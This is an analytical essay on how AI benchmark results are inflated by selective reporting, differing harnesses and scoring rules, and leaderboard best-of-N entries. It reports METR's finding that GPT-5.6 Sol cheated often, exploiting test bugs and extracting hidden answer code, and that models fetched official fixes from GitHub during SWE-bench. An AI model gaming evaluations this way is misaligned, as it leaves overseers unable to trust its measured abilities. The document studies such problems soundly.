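| Best 1 | 2.04 | 6.1 points |

Suppose two models perform equally well on average across 30 tests, and one developer reports only the eight on which its model does best. The model appears to lead by 3.6 points, although it trails by an average of 1.3 on the other 22. A model that was 2 points worse overall would still lead by 1.6 on its best eight. The rival's developer could likewise report only its own model's best eight, and both companies could then truthfully announce a lead on the tests they reported.

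Leading on every test in an announcement is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the developer had named its eight tests in advance, a model only as good as its rival would lead on all of them by chance once in 256 tries. If the developer can choose from 30 results, it will find at least eight leads more than 99% of the time.

Real tests are not independent, since a model that does well on one coding test usually does well on others. But even if the 30 tests formed six groups of five, with the same difference on every test within a group, the best eight would still show an average lead of about 3.1 points.

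The same choice matters much less for estimates of progress over time. On the score curve with a slope of 4, a model at 50% that appears to be at 53.6% seems 0.036 units more capable, which equals a little over three weeks of frontier progress. At 90%, where the curve is flatter, the same 3.6 points equal about two and a half months. A lead of a few weeks can decide which of two rivals seems to be ahead, but it barely affects a trend over several years. The trend's slope would change only if, over time, developers became more selective or had more tests to choose from.

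### Do models look stronger on the tests developers report?

Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion in Epoch AI's data. They sorted benchmarks by whether any of eight leading developers had ever publicly reported a score on them, and called the reported ones "optimized-for". If developers train for these benchmarks, or publish mainly good scores, models should look more capable on them than on the others.

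The ignored tests tended to be newer and harder, so Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had the most scores. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group. To put both estimates on one scale, they placed the same benchmark in both groups as an anchor, and repeated the calculation with a different anchor each time. (Their description counts 19 benchmarks but later refers to 20 anchors.)

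On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The paper calls this a sixth of a year of progress, but at its main rate of 0.55 units a year it is 0.22 years, closer to a fifth. The rate of 0.69 units a year that Ho and colleagues found after April 2024 would give a sixth.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues then split the benchmarks into two random groups, 100 times for each anchor. The random groups differed at least as much as the real ones in 22% of splits on average, ranging from 10% to 37% depending on the anchor. They concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of developers optimizing for benchmarks or reporting scores strategically.

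That is a fair description of the result, but the test could easily have missed a real effect. Random groups of nine and ten benchmarks differ a lot by chance. If those differences roughly follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant. That is four to six months of progress, so the test would usually have missed a bias of two or three months.

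The definition of "optimized-for" also makes the comparison less precise. A test that a single developer mentioned once counts the same as SWE-bench Verified, which became standard in launches. If developers had trained hard for a few of the nine tests and ignored the rest, the average would hide most of the effect. The reported group also leans towards mathematics, coding and computer use, while the unreported benchmarks include creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. A gap between the groups could therefore reflect real gains in the skills that customers pay for, because developers worked on those skills.

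The comparison is better at detecting training for particular tests than at detecting withheld scores. If a developer reports a benchmark when its model does well and skips it when the next model does badly, the benchmark still counts as reported, and the withheld score looks like any other blank in the table. Epoch AI also ran three of the nine reported benchmarks itself, so a developer can't hide a weak result on those.

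The gap of 0.12 units, if real, would affect the trend only to the extent that it had grown over time. Even if it had grown from zero between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, it would have added at most about 0.05 units a year, a tenth of the measured rate.

### Ordinary reasons for a missing score

A missing score is weak evidence that a model did badly. The *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* lists four possible reasons for one: the developer didn't run the test, the developer ran it but didn't publish the result, the developer left the result out for strategic reasons, or the test didn't apply to the model. Readers can't tell from public records which reason applies.

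Saturation explains many of the gaps. None of the four frontier models in that assessment had a published score on MMLU or MATH-500, while Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, had published scores of 90.6% and 98.6%. A frontier developer gains nothing from showing a score that several rivals also have, but a newer developer can use the same score to show that it has caught up. The rankings from Baack and colleagues fit this explanation, since MMLU was 35th among closed models and first among fully open-source models. If developers drop a test because every model does well on it, they hide very little about which model is better.

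Developers may also leave out a test because of its cost. Multiple-choice tests are cheap to run, but tests in which a model works for hours on each task are not. A developer may also have lost confidence in a test. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives no score on SWE-bench Pro, but the company had explained in July why it considered that test broken. An explanation published before a launch is more convincing than one offered after a rival has pointed out the missing score.

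Developers sometimes publish weak results. Sarvam-105B's published scores include 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 64.7% for Claude Opus 5. A new developer may gain more from appearing on the same tests as the leaders than it loses from a low score.

### Two launches compared

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* appeared in July 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* followed in September with a table that also covers Opus 5. Outside the customer quotes, the text of Anthropic's announcement names seven benchmarks, and only three of them are in OpenAI's table:

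| Benchmark | Anthropic's claim for Opus 5 in July | Opus 5 in OpenAI's table | GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Better than all other models | Absent | Absent |
| GDPval-AA | State of the art | Absent | Absent |
| CursorBench 3.2 | Within 0.5% of Claude Fable 5's best, at half the cost | Absent | Absent |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Three times the next-best score | 30.2% | 99.9% |
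| AutomationBench | About 1.5 times the next-best pass rate at equal cost | 26.9% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Better than every other model at any given cost | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws | Absent | Absent |

OpenAI's figures support Anthropic's claims where the two overlap. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1%, so Opus 5's 26.9% was about 1.5 times as high, as Anthropic claimed. Astra then beat Opus 5 on all three tests with scores in the table above. The table doesn't show whether Astra would also have won on Frontier-Bench, where Opus 5 had led in July, or why OpenAI left that test out.

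Anthropic says that Opus 5 trails Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, in cybersecurity and biology research. It presents the gap as a safety feature, because it deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. A company has less to lose by admitting a weakness when the stronger model is also its own and customers may find the weakness reassuring.

OpenAI goes further and prints results where competitors win. Its table has 40 rows, and 27 include a score from another company. Astra leads in 21 of those, ties in one and trails in five. Its clearest loss is on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where it scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also beat it on that test. The other four losses are on two versions of FrontierCode, a coding test, where it trails by less than half a point, and on two indices that Artificial Analysis calculates from several tests.

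Readers have to go down to the table to find these losses. The announcement opens with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (which OpenAI ran with two harness settings changed) and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Many readers, and some journalists, will remember only those three numbers. Choosing which results go first is also a kind of selection, but the study of 2025 announcements doesn't capture it because every named benchmark was treated the same regardless of position.

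Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a score in only eight of the table's 40 rows, and Fable 5.1 in only 17. Six rows measure alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, and only one of those includes a competitor. Most of the rows without a competitor show that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how it compares with other developers' models.

Fifteen rows give percentages for both Astra and Fable 5.1 on tests where a higher score is better. Astra leads by 5.3 points on average. The standard deviation of the differences is 5.4 points, nearly twice the figure in the worked example. With that much spread, a developer could show a 5.3-point lead for a model no better than its rival by running about 40 tests and publishing the best 15. OpenAI clearly didn't do this, because it included Humanity's Last Exam, on which Astra trails by 7.8 points. A milder preference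 for favorable tests could still account for part of the lead.

The Artificial Analysis figures give some reason to suspect this. Its general index, built from tests OpenAI didn't choose, puts Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra by 65.7 to 61.2. But Artificial Analysis also had to choose its tests, and an index with more mathematics or hacking might have put Astra first.

Comparing launches over time is harder still. Of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam appear in OpenAI's table. The same benchmark name can also refer to different tests. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) charts the figures OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6, including 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (Anthropic reports scores up to 3.8 points higher for its models on that test than OpenAI does, because the companies used different harnesses.) The Astra announcement uses Terminal-Bench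 4.0, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scores 37.3% and Astra 57.9%. Astra could not have led by 20.6 points on the older version, because GPT-5.6 Sol was only 11.2 points short of a perfect score.

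## Different test conditions behind one headline score

Two companies can run the same version of a benchmark and still test their models under different conditions. Their harnesses may differ in the prompt, the worked examples, the tools, the number of attempts, and the limits on reasoning and spending. One company may take a majority vote over several answers, run only part of the task set, or give credit for partly completed tasks. Companies also differ in how they score runs in which a model cheats. Any of these choices can move a score by more than the usual gap between rival models.

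Some of the effects have little to do with ability. Random guessing earns about 25% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI measured only 15% for Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, because it often gave answers in the wrong format and got no credit for them. Internet access can matter too. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, at first let models go online during SWE-bench Verified. In 71% of attempts, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub, which hosts the projects. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

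Reasoning effort is harder to determine, because developers offer several settings and may have others that they don't sell. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra gives each model's highest score across effort settings. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test went from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most results vary by a few points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run.

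### Several attempts and majority votes

If a model has a chance p of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%, chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. On the score curve with a slope of 4, a rise from 40% to 87% looks like 0.58 units of capability, a little over a year of frontier progress, although only the scoring rule has changed.

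A majority vote has a smaller effect. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority of five samples is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

| Chance of success per attempt | Any of four attempts | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 6% |
| 40% | 87% | 32% |
| 60% | 97% | 68% |
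| 80% | 99.8% | 94% |

Extra attempts never hurt under the any-of-four rule, while voting lowers the score on questions that the model usually gets wrong, unless the wrong answers are scattered enough for the right one to win with less than half of the votes. Whether any-of-four is fair depends on whether someone can check the answers. A programmer with good tests can run a model four times and keep the version that passes, but someone who asks a medical question four times can only take a vote, without knowing which answer was right.

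The formula applies to a whole benchmark only if every task is equally hard for the model. A model that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest will score 40% however many attempts it gets. OpenAI published one-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had the same chance of solving every task, its four-attempt score would have been 96%. It failed nearly a third of the tasks all four times, so most of its misses were not bad luck. Astra leads by about 32 points on one attempt and 31 on four, but a chart comparing its four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would show a lead of 43 points.

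Companies have published comparisons that mix test conditions. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported an MMLU score of 90.0% against GPT-4's 86.4%. Google sampled 32 answers to each question from Gemini Ultra and took the majority answer when enough of them agreed, while GPT-4's score came from a simpler prompt with five examples and no vote. With that simpler prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of competition mathematics scores that included its own models' results after a vote over 64 answers. The chart left out the equivalent result for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, which was ahead of xAI's models on single answers.

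A rival's scores can also be out of date. In 2024, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that both were tested on. Developers still routinely copy figures from other companies' reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight gave results from rerunning the rival models under one setup, while 22 took some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere. Sometimes a developer has to copy scores because it can't run the other model.

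### Full and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer through long office tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Software checks an average of 27 things about the finished work per task and gives each task a score between 0 and 1. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports both full credit, the share of tasks on which the model passed every check, and partial credit, the average score over all tasks.

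| Model | Full credit | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by five points on full credit and lost by half a point on partial credit. Its full-credit lead also depended on a setting that let it take several actions in one step, as GPT-5.5 always did. Without that setting, Opus 4.7 finished 13.9% of the tasks, while its partial credit hardly changed.

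Full credit can change much faster than partial credit. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checks, it averages 95% partial credit but gets full credit on only 25% of tasks (0.95²⁷). If it improves to 98% per check, partial credit rises by three points and full credit by 33. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since GPT-5.5 got no credit on 19% of the tasks. But the example shows how a company could make the same improvement look small or large by choosing which score to report.

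When OSWorld 2.0 was released in June 2026, the best result was 20.6% on its main measure, full credit. In September, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 72.6%. The two scores don't show that the best result more than tripled in three months, because OpenAI's figure is for partial credit, which its table states but its main text does not. OpenAI's figure also comes from a later release of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work offline, which *RSIAgent* (2026) counts as 82 of the 108. The closest June figure is therefore the partial-credit score of 54.8%, though that comes from a different set of tasks. OpenAI adds in a footnote that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for its own Fable 5.1 results, so OpenAI used scores from the official settings for the Claude models.

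The choice of measure can also decide which model is ahead. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% full credit and 53.3% partial credit for Qwen-CUA-Max, slightly above Opus 4.8's June result on full credit and slightly below it on partial credit.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested Astra in two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day OpenAI launched the model. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model in it remembers only the notes that it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history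 when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 and the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, so a bigger budget doesn't explain this result.

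OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness understates what its models can do. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which puzzled staff because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game afresh. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI considers the higher score more realistic because it trains its models to work this way and sells them with these features.

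ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The Standard harness supplies everything a player needs to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve them with only that. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was not claiming the model is AGI. Its ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard now labels each result with the harness used.

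Both positions are reasonable, but OpenAI's launch table mixed the two conditions. It compared Astra's 99.9% with Standard harness scores of 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and a footnote said only that Astra had run with two settings changed. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison with Sol. Under the same conditions, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

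The comparison with Claude is less reliable. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level, so 99.9% against 30.2% is weak evidence of which model is better at these games. Nvidia's result isn't necessarily comparable with Astra's either, because a harness made for a particular benchmark can contain help that a general-purpose one doesn't. OpenAI says its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

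### Three readings for a model that cheats

METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

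| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the treatment of cheating changes the result by as much as a year and a half of progress.

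Counting cheating as failure probably makes the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for an estimate in this range.

METR regards none of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, fits that conclusion best because it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR's judgment is sensible, but choosing 11.3 hours because of it and then plotting that figure as new evidence for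 the trend would be circular, since the judgment relied partly on the trend.

The harness may have affected this result too. METR thinks the prompts in its harness and the wording of its tasks can influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

### How much the harness matters in general

Researchers disagree about whether ARC-AGI-3 is typical. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between similar models. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that scores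 for the same model in different harnesses spanned a median of 15.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for repeat entries of the same model and harness.

Leaderboard entries, however, come from different teams on different dates, and some teams put far more work into their harness than others. Liu and Han ran a more controlled comparison, testing seven models in three widely used harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness with nothing changed. On a larger set of tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points across four models.

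They did find a few large effects, in opposite directions. One Qwen model did 8 to 9 points worse in the OpenCode harness than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode did not continue answers that had hit the length limit. A DeepSeek model did 14 points better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. With only 45 tasks, they would also miss a difference of a dozen points about half the time.

Across many benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the range between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. This is consistent with the claim by Zhang and colleagues, which covers only models of similar ability. The top few models on a leaderboard are similar, so the harness can easily reorder them while leaving a trend over several years almost unchanged.

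The evidence suggests that the choice among mature harnesses usually has little effect on a model's score, but that a harness lacking something the model relies on can lower it greatly. In one experiment that Liu and Han cite, a harness scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal code and 73.4% when they connected it fully. More computing doesn't make up for a poor fit. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8% in another, and that it used 65 times as many input tokens in the harness where it scored lower.

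### Epoch AI's check of developers' scores

Epoch AI tested whether developers, who have many ways to raise a score, publish results on GPQA Diamond well above its own. For each of eight developers, it compared the published score of the best model it had tested with its own score for that model. It then checked whether the difference was larger than the random error in its own runs, which is 2 to 3 points for each model.

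| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 0.82 |
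| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, and it found no sign that developers had raised their scores by voting over many samples. (Mistral had not published a score, so its figure comes from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed.)

Each comparison alone could have detected only a gap of about 4 to 6 points or more, so pooling them is more informative. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores gave a figure above Epoch AI's, and the average excess over all seven was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0. That is compatible with anything from no inflation to inflation of about 3 points. Even if real, an excess of 1.1 points hardly matters for a trend, because it equals less than two weeks of frontier progress on the score curve.

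The check covers only one model per developer, and it misses a known exception. In October 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings but can't identify which ones differed, because testers often don't publish their prompts.

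GPQA Diamond is also easy to run the same way everyone else does, since it is multiple-choice and needs no tools. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results on 635 benchmarks and found 181 cases in which more than one organization had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold ignores random error, so some of the gaps are noise, and a gap doesn't show whose score was too high. But developers' honesty on GPQA Diamond doesn't guarantee that their scores on harder-to-run tests will match anyone else's. Only 1.8% of the model and benchmark pairs in the collection had results from more than one party, so this comparison is usually impossible.

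### Which conditions to use

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model in several harnesses if the aim is to judge the model, and in the harness customers will use if the aim is to judge the product. It found that the need for several harnesses varies by benchmark. Different harnesses ranked models in much the same order on one benchmark (a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) and in very different orders on another (0.15).

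A chart of progress needs test conditions that stay comparable for years. Keeping one harness fixed can understate the gains of new models, because developers train them to rely on features that an old harness may lack. Giving each model the best harness of its day avoids that problem but counts harness improvements as model improvements. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model, which would look like more than seven months of progress on a curve with a slope of 4. Rerunning older models in the new harness would separate the two effects, but it costs money and developers often withdraw old models.

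As with audits of test questions, developers have most reason to look for faults in a harness when their own model does badly. OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3 after a surprisingly low score and found a real problem. TNW reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Even if every change is defensible, stopping at the first good result pushes scores up.

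Several groups have proposed rules for reporting. Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to name its harness. They would compare models in one fixed harness, or pair every model with every harness to show how much each contributes. Liu and Han ask researchers to report a plain rerun next to any claimed gain from a harness. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) proposes a small file that software could attach to each result, listing the task subset, the version of the grading code, whether partial credit counts, the harness, the tools and the step limit. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, a system that collects such details from existing sources and flags what is missing.

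The difficulty is getting developers and evaluators to report their test settings. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their collection lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' records included none of these settings, and the outside evaluators' records included about 17% of them. Their format also has a field for a link to a plan registered before the test, which would help readers spot runs that a developer left out, but nobody had filled it in for any of the 635 benchmarks.

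## Entering many model versions and publishing the best

Before launching a model, a company usually has several versions that differ slightly in their final training. If it enters all of them on a leaderboard and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average, even if every measurement was fair. This overestimate is called the winner's curse. This differs from choosing among benchmarks because the company is choosing among its own models on the same benchmark. Academic researchers can inflate their results in the same way by reporting the best of many runs.

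### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose that a developer enters N versions that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score μ plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all N scores fall below x is F(x)^N. With ten versions, the best score has an even chance of passing the level where F(x)^10 = 0.5. At that level F(x) is 0.933, which puts it 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. The average is almost the same:

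expected best score = μ + d(N) × s

d(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it falls below x. The integral gives the average of the largest of N draws:

| Versions entered (N) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, d(N) × s | 0 | 0.56s | 1.16s | 1.54s | 2.00s | 2.25s |

Singh and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the inflation is above zero whenever a developer enters at least two versions and the scores contain any randomness. They estimate its size as s√(2 ln N), which gives 2.1s for ten versions and 2.6s for 27. These estimates are too high because the formula is an approximation for very large N.

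### How a leaderboard turns votes into ratings

The study examined Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in May 2023, later became LMArena and is now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If R is a model's rating, the chance that model A beats model B is

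P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win 64% of their contests. If B also leads C by 100 points, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. The software looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added corrections in May 2026 for two biases in votes from a new kind of contest. One of the biases favored the answer on the left.

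For a model that faces evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its rating after n votes is about 347/√n points. Combining this with d(N) gives the inflation for equally good versions:

| Votes per version | Standard error (s) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 points | 6.2 | 16.9 | 22.0 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 3.6 | 9.8 | 12.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 2.0 | 5.3 | 6.9 |

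Halving the inflation takes four times as many votes per version. A lead of 12.7 points means winning about 52% of contests, which few users would notice, but it can move a model several places where ratings are close together. As with selective reporting of benchmarks, the inflation changes the slope of a progress chart only if it grows over time. With 3,000 votes per version, going from 10 versions to 27 would add only about three points.

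### When the versions really differ

Real versions are not equally good. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of t, the best measured rating will exceed the average version by d(N) × √(t² + s²). Only a share s²/(t² + s²) of that lead is luck. With 27 versions and 3,000 votes for each:

| Spread of true ratings (t) | Lead over the average version | Real part | Lucky part |
|---|---|---|---|
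| 0 points | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 10 points | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 20 points | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The winner's curse shrinks as the versions become more different, although the total gain from entering many of them grows. Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain as bias. That makes sense as a complaint about fairness, because a competitor with one entry can't choose the best of several. In one of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way. But the part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions accurately reflects what voters think of the winning version, as long as the developer releases that version.

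### Private testing before Llama 4

LMArena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and withdraw them at any time. It gave each developer the results privately and, according to its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a sample of up to 20% of the votes. The public leaderboard showed only publicly available models.

LMArena left private contests out of its published data, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. They counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for questions with images, bringing its total to 43. The counts depend on the models identifying their makers correctly. Meta's count also comes from the weeks before it launched Llama 4, when it would have had unusually many versions to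 test.

To see how much extra entries could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each rating had an error margin of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained from it. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version.

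### Unequal shares of the data

Entering more versions also gives a developer more of the prompts that people type into the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, the two companies had 62.8%, or 68 times as much as the leading academic and nonprofit labs combined. The site also picked some models more often than others, which added to the gap. Single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in about 34% of the sampled contests on their busiest days, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

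Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, using another AI model to judge the answers.

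| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, which would be about 200 points on the rating scale, far more than luck could add. MMLU scores stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned what this audience asks and likes without becoming more knowledgeable.

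The researchers also criticized how the site retired models. The site listed 47 as retired, but 205 of its 243 public models were averaging ten or fewer contests in spring 2025. In a simulation with four models, the researchers removed one just as users began asking for tasks that suited it better. Its early losses stayed in the record, and the ranking changed.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings, most convincingly the size of the inflation. An early version of the study claimed that private testing could add more than 100 points. LMArena replied that this number came from a simulation in which the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread between versions. It calculated that 50 entries with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. The exact formula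 gives 14 points for equally good versions, so LMArena is roughly right about how much luck alone can add.

The study's current text claims a gain of about 50 points from entering 20 versions, although a summary box gives 100 points for ten. The lower claim requires the versions' true ratings to vary by about 27 points. The 38-point gap between the two larger Aya models makes that plausible, but one pair is weak evidence. LMArena doesn't consider such a gain a distortion, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

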